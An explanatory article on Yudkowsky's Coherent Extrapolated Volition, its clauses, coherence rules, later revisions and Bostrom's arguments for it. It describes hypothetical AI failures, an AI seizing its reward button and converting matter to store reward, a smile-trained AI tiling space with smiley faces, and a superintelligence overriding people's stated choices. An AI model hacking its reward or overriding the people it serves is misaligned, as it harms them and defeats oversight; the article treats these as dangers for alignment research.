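# Coherent Extrapolated Volition: existential safeguard or utopian social design?

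## What danger is Coherent Extrapolated Volition meant to guard against?

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is the proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, to the extent that those wishes agree. Its proponents say it would protect against an AI that kills everyone or permanently locks in the wrong values. Its critics answer that giving one optimiser control of the world is still social design on the largest scale.

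The idea comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is a working paper with many jokes, and Yudkowsky expected it to be out of date within weeks. He later added a note saying that this had taken two days. The essay discusses what a superintelligence should aim at, but not how to build one or how to give it an aim.

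### Superintelligence, Friendliness and existential risk

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at practically every cognitive task. One reason to expect one to arrive quickly is an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, which Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this the intelligence explosion. If he was right, the builders' code is only a starting point, because the AI will rewrite it many times.

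Yudkowsky thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". An optimisation process pushes the world towards whatever states score highest on some measure, and the phrase doesn't suggest a person with moods and a conscience. Similarly, calling an AI "Friendly" in his sense refers to its goals, not its feelings. A Friendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity, and an unfriendly AI is one whose goals are not, whether or not it dislikes anyone.

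The usual name for this danger, existential risk, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term therefore covers both extinction and a world where people survive but have lost most of what their future could have held. That loss must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

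He sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people live on in some form but can never develop beyond what they are. In a "shriek", our descendants surpass present humanity, but only within an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a successor civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have all but disappeared.

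Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the "bangs". He ordered the list roughly by probability and offered it only as a basis for discussion. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

### Why an AI needs no malice to be lethal

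Yudkowsky's two examples from 2004 have the same structure. In one, the builders wire up a reward button, press it whenever the AI pleases its users, and make the AI's goal to increase the total reward. While the AI is weak, it can raise the total only by pleasing people, so it does. A much stronger AI can write the number into memory itself. Pleasing the users then no longer affects the total, and storing a bigger number takes more memory and so more matter, which could include the ground the users stand on. The end state Yudkowsky described is a solar system tiled with ever-larger floating-point representations of total reward (floating point is the ordinary way a computer stores very large quantities).

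His other example is an AI trained to make humans smile. It may end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and fill the solar system with them. He later applied this example to a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result as the emotional values of more intelligent machines.

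Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the scenario contradicts itself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that face-recognition systems were already identifying specific people in surveillance video.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial, but sorting a new picture under the concept the trainer had in mind is much harder. If the builders of a training set label several smiles as positive and a number of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative, "smiling human face" fits every label, but so does "anything smile-shaped, molecular sculptures included." No example in the set separates the two concepts, because nobody thought to include a molecular smiley.

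Training data leaves a great deal of room for such mismatches. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into positive and negative. Any training set people could assemble is consistent with a vast number of these divisions, and which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story he admitted he could never trace to a source. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then correctly classifies 100 new photographs from the same collection. In the Pentagon's tests, it does no better than chance. The network has learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs in the collection came from cloudy days and all the forest photographs from sunny ones.

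On this view, Hibbard's plan would fail even if the AI had a flawless concept of a human smile. The AI would behave well while pleasing people was its only way to get smiles. Once it had its own advanced technology, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. In 2004 Hibbard amended his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

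Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails, because an AI may recognise a difference and still have a goal to which the difference is irrelevant. But the counting argument supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky sometimes draws from it. It shows that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new conditions. The probability of the fatal generalisation depends on how a particular system generalises, which counting possible concepts cannot determine. Yudkowsky wavered on this in his 2004 essay, writing first that an AI trained on smiles "may" acquire such a goal and some pages later that it "will" tile the solar system. The argument supports only "may", though that is arguably enough to worry about if nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

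### Three problems, one of which CEV addresses

Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky laid it out, requires the builders to solve three separate problems.

- **Goal stability.** An AI that improves itself keeps rewriting its own code, and its goal has to stay the same throughout. Yudkowsky called the thing that must not change an "abstract invariant", and he thought that preserving a well-specified one was relatively straightforward in theory.
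- **Choice of task.** The builders must choose "something nice to do with the AI". He rated this as middling in theoretical difficulty. CEV is his answer to it.
- **Safe specification.** The builders need a framework for writing down a goal that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He called this "the hard part", and the reward button and the smiley faces are his illustrations of it.

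An AI can keep its goal stable and still have the wrong goal. One of the easier ways to exterminate humanity, on Yudkowsky's list, is to have a theory of intelligence good enough to keep the goal fixed through every round of self-improvement, but lack the understanding needed to choose a goal that does what the programmer thinks it does. Other routes require even less understanding. Builders might combine components that happen to work until something starts improving itself, breed programs by directed evolution, which doesn't keep any goal stable, or simply use more computing power. Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation, made that last route easier every year, but Yudkowsky thought extra computing power didn't help at all in making an AI Friendly.

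If the builders can't specify a task safely, it doesn't matter which task they choose. A team that attempted CEV without solving this problem would be in Hibbard's position. It would try to convey "what humanity would want", and the AI might pursue something that only resembled this during testing. Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome", and that people who argue over them are planning the victory party before the battle. He compared this to explaining why one wants to fly to London instead of explaining a Boeing 747.

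CEV directly addresses the danger that builders choose a bad task for an AI and then succeed in making the AI carry it out. On its own, it does nothing to stop an AI from killing people through a botched specification. Yudkowsky called the choice of task a life-or-death problem in its own right, and observed that most revolutions that win power then fail at being nice and wreak havoc.

Yudkowsky had himself been confidently wrong about AI. By his own account, he believed at sixteen that a sufficiently powerful self-improving process would turn out Friendly without further help, and he did not acknowledge a problem until he was twenty. His later autobiographical essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes how he looked back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He wrote that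 he had always claimed to be taking the risk of a fundamental mistake into account, but that the possibility had never been real to him.

### Why a short list of principles would not be enough

Yudkowsky argued that giving an AI a short list of good rules would end in disaster, even if the list were installed exactly as its builders intended. Builders who have solved the technical problems will be tempted to do this. The best-known example of such a list is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and Yudkowsky mockingly called lists of this type the "Four Great Moral Principles".

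In his argument, U(x) stands for how good an outcome x is by human standards. It is the sum U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), with one term for each thing that moves people, which might include safety, liberty, companionship and curiosity. (The figure 245 is only illustrative; he asserted that human psychology contains hundreds of drives.) The builders copy ten of these terms imperfectly, as V₁ to V₁₀, and the AI maximises V₁(x) + … + V₁₀(x). Some harm comes from copying errors, such as any mismatch between V₁ and U₁, but far more comes from the 235 terms that nobody copied, which carry a weight of zero. An optimiser will give up any amount of something with zero weight for the smallest gain in something that counts, so if safety is on the list and liberty is not, it would impose a permanent worldwide curfew to prevent one sprained ankle.

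Yudkowsky conceded that human minds do not use utility functions, so the notation introduces some distortion. The argument still holds, because it requires only that people care about many things and that a powerful AI ignores most of them.

Jack Williamson's science-fiction story "With Folded Hands" depicts such a world. Its robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress, but they disregard the other things people love, including liberty. Humanity survives, but the outcome is a crunch in Bostrom's classification, and Yudkowsky judged that "the future of humankind is lost". He thought the scenario was unlikely, though, because people careless enough to choose such a crude goal would probably also botch the engineering and kill everyone.

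Short lists of rules work tolerably well between humans. Parents and legislators get by with them because the listener shares their emotional make-up and fills in what the rules leave out. An AI has no such background unless somebody builds it in. Yudkowsky complained that people who write such lists imagine how their commandments would affect an attentive human student and expect the same from a machine. Most of them would be copying only ten sentences that sound right to people with human drives, not the drives themselves.

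A longer list from the builders could still be incomplete. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, discusses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves. The list starts with life, consciousness and activity, continues through health, pleasure and happiness, and then has 25 more items. The entry judges even this list incomplete, and holds that the only way to complete it is to analyse human minds.

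A complete list would also have the fault of never changing after it was installed. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks with a superintelligence would have told it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky noted that, within living memory, black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus. He supposed that some common practice today would look as bad to later generations, and his candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A respectable modern goal such as "liberal democratic values" has the same problem. The people who defined it would predictably want to revise their definition after further discussion, and could be stuck with the first draft a million years later.

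These objections apply to a list that serves as the whole purpose of an AI with unlimited power. They apply much less to rules that restrain a weaker system doing limited jobs under human direction, and Arbital's entry itself recommends that kind of system for a first attempt.

If a list of values allowed amendments, the builders would have to specify which amendments count as improvements, since values can drift as easily as they can progress. An instruction to "do what is right" would give the AI nothing definite to calculate. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, describes CEV as an argument that programming in what we think our desires are would not be sufficient. The Greeks in the example would have needed to give their AI a question that was precise enough for a machine to work on, but whose answer could be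 something no Greek yet believed.

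## What would an AI built on it do?

An AI built on CEV would first have to find out what people want, in a sense that Yudkowsky introduced with a story about two boxes. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows where the diamond is. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would want if somebody corrected his mistakes, is to have box B.

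Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and he named box A only because he guessed wrong. The helper could tell Fred about box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand over box B without comment, or slip the diamond into box A. He could even let Fred open the empty box, to teach him to choose more carefully. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle which of these is best, and some treat Fred with more respect than others. It only shows that a helper is wrong to hand over box A and think the job is done because Fred got what he asked for, since Fred will be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently.

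Extrapolation means working out what a person would want if better informed, more thoughtful and closer to who they wish to be. With the boxes, this step is so short that people don't notice it and simply say that Fred wants box B. It is much longer if the question is what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to have. In the story he is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Small accidents along the way would produce different Freds who wrote different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But some of his current wishes are already relevant. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

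Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. People are bad at extrapolating one another's volition, and they have an evolved tendency to meddle in others' lives "for their own good". Yudkowsky did not hold a powerful AI to the same limit. He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie explaining why Fred's wish was dangerous, then granting it because Fred told it to stop arguing. Exempting the AI assumes that it predicts people well and has no urge to meddle, and its builders would have to achieve both.

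### Fred's wish to kill Steve

Extrapolating what a person would want is harder when they aren't just missing facts. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that beings of pure energy are a myth. With less hatred, Fred would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it.

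Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would see Fred's later horror as no different from his regret at opening the empty box.

Fred's extrapolated volition excludes the murder because of his own beliefs about hatred and hopes for himself. The procedure itself does not forbid killing. If Fred still endorsed murder out of hatred no matter how much he learned and reflected, his volition would include it, and Steve's safety would depend on what everyone else, including Steve, wanted.

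### The clauses of the definition

The 2004 definition of CEV begins with what people would wish "if we knew more" and adds seven more clauses. Yudkowsky called the wording poetic and explained each clause.

Knowing more means having the facts right, as with the diamond, but even this can go wrong. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, and still be indignant when box A turns out to be empty. His wishes would then contradict each other, and a single correction wouldn't reconcile them.

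"Thought faster" refers to reasoning better from the same facts. A person might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would prefer a neat solution that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking smarter, with more neurons or computing power.

The case of Steve falls under "were more the people we wished we were". Here Yudkowsky distinguished "human", what people are, from "humane", what they, being human, wish they were. Extrapolating towards the humane can make a wish easier or harder to predict. Somebody who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But if somebody hasn't settled what kind of person to become, hundreds of their later decisions may depend on that one.

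This clause looks circular, because the AI needs a standard of improvement before it can improve anyone. Yudkowsky wanted the standard to come from the person, in stages. The AI would first work out how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then how that wiser version of you would define it, and so on, keeping track of how far it had moved from the person it started with. This removes the circularity, but it gives your present self and the first few steps a great deal of influence over the result.

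Yudkowsky included the phrase "had grown up farther together" because people change one another. An AI that extrapolated each person separately would predict what they would become if they made all their decisions in isolation. He wanted the prediction to include social life, partly for accuracy and partly because he thought living together helps to make people nicer. He allowed people's extrapolated wishes to exclude some influences, and gave the example of the most appealing trash-talk television show.

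Two further clauses limit when the AI may act on the result. The extrapolation has to "converge", meaning that it reaches much the same result however the undecided parts of the future turn out. If humanity's wishes depend on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. People's wishes also have to "cohere", meaning that they agree with one another. Yudkowsky said he did not mean a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60%.

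The remaining clauses apply the method to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people a say over which of their desires count. The AI would have to find out whether Fred wants his hatred included in his volition before working out what that volition is. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" means the AI could rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

Yudkowsky thought that no computer program written in the ordinary way could do any of this. He assumed that builders would teach a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate. He described the ideal result as an experiment on every mind, such as inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, or seeing what opinions they hold after growing up for another fifty years. The AI would predict the outcome using models of people as detailed as the task required.

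A whole population might be easier to predict than any one of its members. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. The AI also has to limit how detailed its simulations are, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky thought avoiding such simulations might make individual predictions less accurate. He also worried that it could bias the results or stop the extrapolation from getting started, and he had no answer to this in 2004.

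### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how an extrapolated wish can be less than solid. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them once he had worked out more of the theory.

Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. If a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it more accurately than that, the wish has some spread. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. A person who would not want the banana if they got it, but would complain bitterly if they didn't, is muddled about bananas.

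Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, a brief explanation is enough: Fred would accept box B as soon as somebody told him about the diamond. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky put Fred's rejection of the murder in this category. At long distance, the present person would find their extrapolated wish too incomprehensible to be outraged by it.

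These quantities trade off against each other. Further extrapolation can clear up a person's confusions and settle their doubts, but it usually moves the wish further from anything the living person would recognise.

### Why a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes"

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes have little spread or muddle and meet no strong opposition. It rises when more people actively agree, and when they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls when more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. He wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create.

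Influence is whatever the AI does to the world because people's extrapolated volitions agree. Yudkowsky proposed that the more of the future an action would close off, the more agreement it should need. Preventing one narrow set of outcomes leaves nearly everything else possible, so it needs relatively little agreement, and the warning may come from versions of people very distant from their present selves. Steering humanity into one narrow set of outcomes needs a great deal of agreement because it rules out almost everything else. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

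Yudkowsky's example is cheesecake. Suppose the AI extrapolates people extremely far and finds an 80% probability that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thought this might not justify encouraging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify preventing them from destroying the cheesecakes they already have.

Measuring actions by how much of the future they close off stops an AI from describing any positive plan as a prohibition, by "preventing" every future except the one it had in mind. But a prohibition can still be a serious imposition. A superintelligence would stop somebody from throwing away a cheesecake, for a reason that neither they nor anyone they know could understand. The rule makes this kind of interference easier to justify than a positive command. In other cases, people might care much more about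 getting rid of the thing that distant selves wanted to protect.

### A toy calculation

Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing wishes against each other, so the arithmetic here is only an illustration. In a community of 100 people, 60 might have a weak and rather muddled wish to drain a lake and build on it, while 10 have a strong, clear wish to keep the lake and 30 don't care. Strength and clarity each run from 0 to 1, and a group's weight is its size multiplied by both.

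| Case | Sixty who would drain the lake | Ten who would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 | 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 |
| The sixty become clearer, from 0.5 to 0.7 | 60 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 8.4 | 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 |

With the starting figures, the ten outweigh the sixty and the AI leaves the lake alone. If the sixty's clarity rises above 0.675 and nothing else changes, they outweigh the ten. More knowledge and reflection could produce that change, so the result may depend on how far the AI extrapolates before it weighs the two sides.

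A narrow lead would probably not be enough to get the lake drained. Draining it is a "yes", which under Yudkowsky's rule requires strong agreement without strong opposition, and 8.4 against 8.1 doesn't meet that standard. The same rule would restrain the ten. If they wanted to drain the lake and the sixty mildly objected, the ten would lead by 8.1 to 6, but nearly half of the total weight would still be against them.

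The choice of formula matters as much as the numbers. If the AI counted strength and ignored clarity, the original sixty would have a weight of 12 against 9 for the ten. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes which way each factor should push the result, but not by how much. It doesn't specify whether to multiply the factors, add them or do something more complicated, or how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

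### What happens when wishes do not agree

The word "coherent" in CEV is an instruction that the AI should act only on the parts of humanity's extrapolated wishes that fit together. People sometimes take it as a promise that those wishes will fit together, a reading Yudkowsky rejected in a remark quoted in the LessWrong entry on CEV. Where extrapolation could lead to several different outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable routes to them open and not choose between them itself.

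If the prediction as a whole is too chaotic, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown rather than guess. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely", and he called forcing a confident answer out of an inadequate method "a huge no-no". The AI may also conclude that there is nothing humanity can be said to want in this sense.

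He did allow the AI a little searching before it gave up. It could extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without running into vetoes from their more distant selves. If that failed, it could try the steps in one other order, and after that it should stop. A person would also check that the final answer made sense. The search has to stay small because anyone who tries enough definitions of "want" will eventually find one under which people seem to agree. Arbital's entry similarly warns that if builders make a dozen attempts at defining CEV, the version that finally passes will probably be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden, and its builders won't be able to tell it from a flawless one.

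Yudkowsky pictured a fairly modest job for the AI. He guessed that extrapolated people would want it to satisfice, meaning to stop once it found a good enough solution. It would apply "emergency first aid to human civilization" but leave humanity to do its own work and decide its own future. Such measures might need only rough predictions, because he expected agreement to be strongest where the need was most obvious. But the procedure itself doesn't limit the AI to modest measures, so if people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough on something much more ambitious, the AI would do that.

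### How the procedure could rewrite itself

Yudkowsky expected the first version of the procedure to have flaws, but it had to be good enough for the AI to work out a better one. The AI would start from a definite method for extrapolating people's wishes and use it to determine which method they would prefer. The question could then broaden to what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. At its broadest, the task is to "write a piece of code that humanity wants to run". That code might not extrapolate anyone's wishes or even be a Friendly AI.

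The AI would therefore have to act on a wish not to have such an AI. If people's extrapolated wishes were against it, it would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down in an orderly way. It would also look ahead for objections. Yudkowsky summarizes this as "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He also expected a gradual change to direct voting. The AI would override people's choices only because those choices differ from their volitions, and as people became wiser and better informed, that difference would shrink until their votes could decide matters.

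An AI that is trying to achieve a goal has a reason to keep that goal as it is, so most descriptions of such an AI would make this kind of self-replacement hard to explain. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply from June 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) described an AI that would regard its own decision-making as an approximation to what extrapolated humanity would decide. If extrapolated humanity would decide to change the AI's code, then changing the code is the decision the AI is trying to reproduce. This AI would not treat human wishes as data and try to satisfy them. An AI with that aim could do well by altering people so that they were easy to satisfy.

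Yudkowsky had a technical reason for writing "decide" where others would write "want". Human minds don't run on utility functions, so a score for each outcome can't capture everything they do, such as choosing whether to look for the best option or settle for an adequate one. An AI that copied people's decisions could copy this one too. The LessWrong entry on CEV describes the result of extrapolation as something that generates the AI's utility function, which is simpler but not what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2004. He also admitted that he wasn't sure how to define his version formally, so the feature that lets the procedure replace itself safely existed only as a description in words.

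Yudkowsky accepted that rewriting could turn two satisfactory first versions into different final ones, each the best by its own standard. The AI might survey the possibilities and find that one clearly stood out. If none did, he was content with any that gave people a good place to live.

### The later statement, and the fate of the 2004 rules

Yudkowsky's later account of CEV, in Arbital's entry as of August 2023, is plainer. It describes what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, with better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. The AI would act on this to whatever extent most people, extrapolated this way, would predictably want the same things.

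The knowledge condition is almost unchanged from 2004. "Thought faster" now means hearing more arguments and judging them better. Somebody who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Becoming the person one wishes to be now largely means gaining self-knowledge. In Arbital's example, a person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes believes they do it out of goodness. They would change their mind if they saw a printout of their own emotions and found how bitter they felt towards people who wear them.

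Considering "all the arguments" becomes riskier as the AI becomes more powerful. A list of everything that could change a person's mind might include rotating spiral patterns that disrupt the brain without giving the person any reasons. Alignment Forum's *normative extrapolated volition*, a companion entry about extrapolating a single person, therefore counts only arguments that people would endorse as valid. The extrapolation would also have to determine which arguments those are, and get this right early, because a bad argument admitted at the start could corrupt every later judgement about which arguments are bad.

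None of the three later changes corresponds to growing up together, and an AI could apply each of them to one person at a time. Either Yudkowsky came to think that social life would need no separate attention once everyone had heard all the arguments, or the shorter statement leaves it out. The omission is a loss if the 2004 essay was right that living together helps make people nicer.

Arbital's later entry explains partial agreement more clearly than the essay does. Nearly all extrapolated people might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza topping. According to the entry, the AI would then prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If a method found no agreement even about the paperclips, the result would be so surprising that its builders should suspect the method.

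One person's tastes can be inconsistent too. Somebody might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and experiments in behavioural economics have found circular preferences like these. The AI could still help by offering all three at once and seeing which one the person picked, or by working out what they would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. It could also let them choose their own toppings and only make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous. These approaches are all sensible, but they can give different answers, and the example offers no general rule for choosing between them.

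The later entry keeps the idea that a few people with a strong wish may outweigh many with a weak one. It does not repeat the scheme of spread, muddle and distance, or the rule that a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes". Within two days of writing his original essay, Yudkowsky had come to see the rules about coherence and influence mainly as possible features of a lasting arrangement for people to live under. He thought they might still appear in the initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs, but he no longer assumed they belonged there. He left them in the text to show that he was still working things out.

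## Why do its proponents call it a safeguard and not a plan for a better society?

Yudkowsky moved those rules because he had come to separate two purposes CEV might serve. One is to be an initial dynamic, which only has to find out which arrangement humanity wants. The other is to be the lasting arrangement itself, which he calls a Nice Place to Live.

People who call CEV a safeguard have in mind its initial dynamic, the procedure the AI starts with. On this account, the builders set up the procedure to find out how people should live instead of deciding that themselves, and the AI replaces it if people turn out to want something else. Yudkowsky thought the replacement might be another superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution or a god. He tried not to treat CEV as a forecast of the actual future, even though it looked to him like a pleasant future.

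### What he left out of the first program

He did sketch how CEV could work as a permanent home, with three further arrangements:

- The AI should choose a small set of universal background rules and not optimise every detail of individual lives.
- People should be able to see how the rules work, so that they can understand, predict and alter their world.
- There should be few enough rules for a person to learn them all in a reasonable time.

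He used "rules" to mean the way nature appears to behave, not laws that somebody enforces. One current rule is that people grow old, get weaker and sicker, slowly lose neurons and die, which he described as the opposite of what he would choose. He thought a world with rules of this kind would be easier to understand than any modern legal system.

Yudkowsky gave seven reasons for keeping this brief design for a society out of the first program. Its arrangements are complicated, so they would make the program harder to write. They are guesses, so they would add chances to be wrong. They are only means to an end, and they matter only if people want to live inside humanity's volition. A decent initial dynamic should be able to work them out. Removing them from the structure later would be harder than adding them later. Finally, they are too much fun to speculate about.

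The most important reason is that whatever the AI starts with may be hard to remove. Yudkowsky gave the same reason for not starting with an AI that simply grants each person their own wish, though he thought humanity might end up with a system like that. If everyone's wishes govern only their own affairs, nobody can change the rules about where one person's affairs stop and another's begin, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. A collective procedure can replace itself with an individual one, but only if enough extrapolated people want it to. Yudkowsky said that if the change had been possible only in the other direction, he would have argued for starting with individuals.

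### Did he call CEV obsolete?

According to an older version of the LessWrong wiki's entry, Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after he published it in 2004. A later copy of the entry omits this statement, but at least one reader took it to mean that he had disavowed the idea.

In the section that separates the initial dynamic from the Nice Place to Live, Yudkowsky admitted that he had been conflating the two when he first wrote the essay. He called the essay "already obsolete" and said that nothing he had tried to write in three years had still matched his thinking by the time he published it. He then went through what needed changing, and the only change he made was to reclassify the rules about coherence and influence.

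Yudkowsky thought those rules would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to escape. If most extrapolated people strongly wanted a different procedure, they might have to settle for a compromise between it and the old one. He was happy for people to compromise when they write ordinary rules, but not when they write the rules for making rules. A requirement to compromise is itself a rule for making rules, and people who have to compromise over abolishing it will almost never get rid of it. He therefore thought that a strong enough win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

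Yudkowsky kept the proposal itself. The section's heading describes CEV as an initial dynamic, and most of the essay's arguments for CEV come after that section. He wrote that, for all he knew, he might scrap CEV in 2005, but Arbital's much later entry still presents it as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence if the builders are extremely confident that they can give the system a complicated goal.

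The wiki's report was therefore wrong about the proposal, but the correction weakens the claim that CEV is a safeguard. The rules Yudkowsky reclassified include the one requiring the AI to be cautious about acting and quick to stop. If a strong enough agreement can rewrite everything at the start, people can escape the programmers' mistakes more easily, but a large majority can also discard protections that a smaller group relies on. Yudkowsky thought the programmers' mistakes were the greater danger.

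### Builders who might be wrong about everything

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom counted seven arguments for CEV in Yudkowsky's essay. He judged that three were versions of the same point, that nobody can write an explicit set of rules for an AI without unintended consequences. The other four are about leaving room for moral progress, not hijacking humanity's destiny, not giving people a reason to fight over the AI, and keeping humanity in charge.

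Yudkowsky counted regret among the dangers. Humanity might survive and then spend eternity wishing that the programmers had done something else. He called this "Singularity Regret", after the Singularity, the time when machines overtake human intelligence. He complained that no other proposal he had seen allowed for it, and that people offered their principles for an AI without ever asking what would happen if the principles were wrong.

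Programmers who give an AI a list of values could add a way to replace the list or shut the AI down, but they would have to get that right as well. CEV needs no separate provision for this because the procedure can already replace itself or shut down.

Bostrom gave reasons to expect that the builders would be wrong about morality. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. People in medieval Europe thought it respectable to watch a political prisoner being tortured to death, and Parisians in the sixteenth century burned cats for entertainment. Every past age has had moral beliefs that now look terrible, and he saw no reason to think ours is an exception.

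Even builders who had found the correct moral theory would have to get its details right. Bostrom's example is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. The builders would still have to decide whether pleasures can cancel out pains, whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one, and how to add up pleasure in an infinite population. A wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic, and the risk of error grows with each question. For example, a team with a 90% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions would have only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

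The best-known example of this argument is that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Arbital's entry asks what they should have done if they had to program one, supposing they were clever enough to notice that people sometimes change their minds and that they might not be right about everything.

The Greeks could ask the AI to predict what people would believe in a thousand years and to act on that. But the AI's own behaviour would affect those beliefs, and if it did nothing, people might by then have tampered with their own brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss. According to the entry, the Greeks would therefore need to specify which kinds of change count as progress. They could ask for more facts, arguments and self-knowledge without knowing that these would lead them away from valuing glorious death.

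The example is persuasive partly because modern readers already agree with the outcome, which the Greeks wouldn't. In the entry's scenario, they look at the result before switching the AI on and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in combat. A procedure that worked perfectly would have looked to them like a failure. The example gives people a good reason not to install their present values permanently. It also means that the builders' reaction to the outcome is a poor test of whether the procedure has worked, and they have few other tests.

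### Why the programmers should get no extra votes

A small team that built the first superintelligence might end up deciding everyone else's future. Yudkowsky considers AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a bigger vote than other people. Bostrom added that the team couldn't escape the responsibility by abandoning the project, since doing so would also affect the whole course of history. He saw CEV as a way for the programmers to share their influence with all of humanity.

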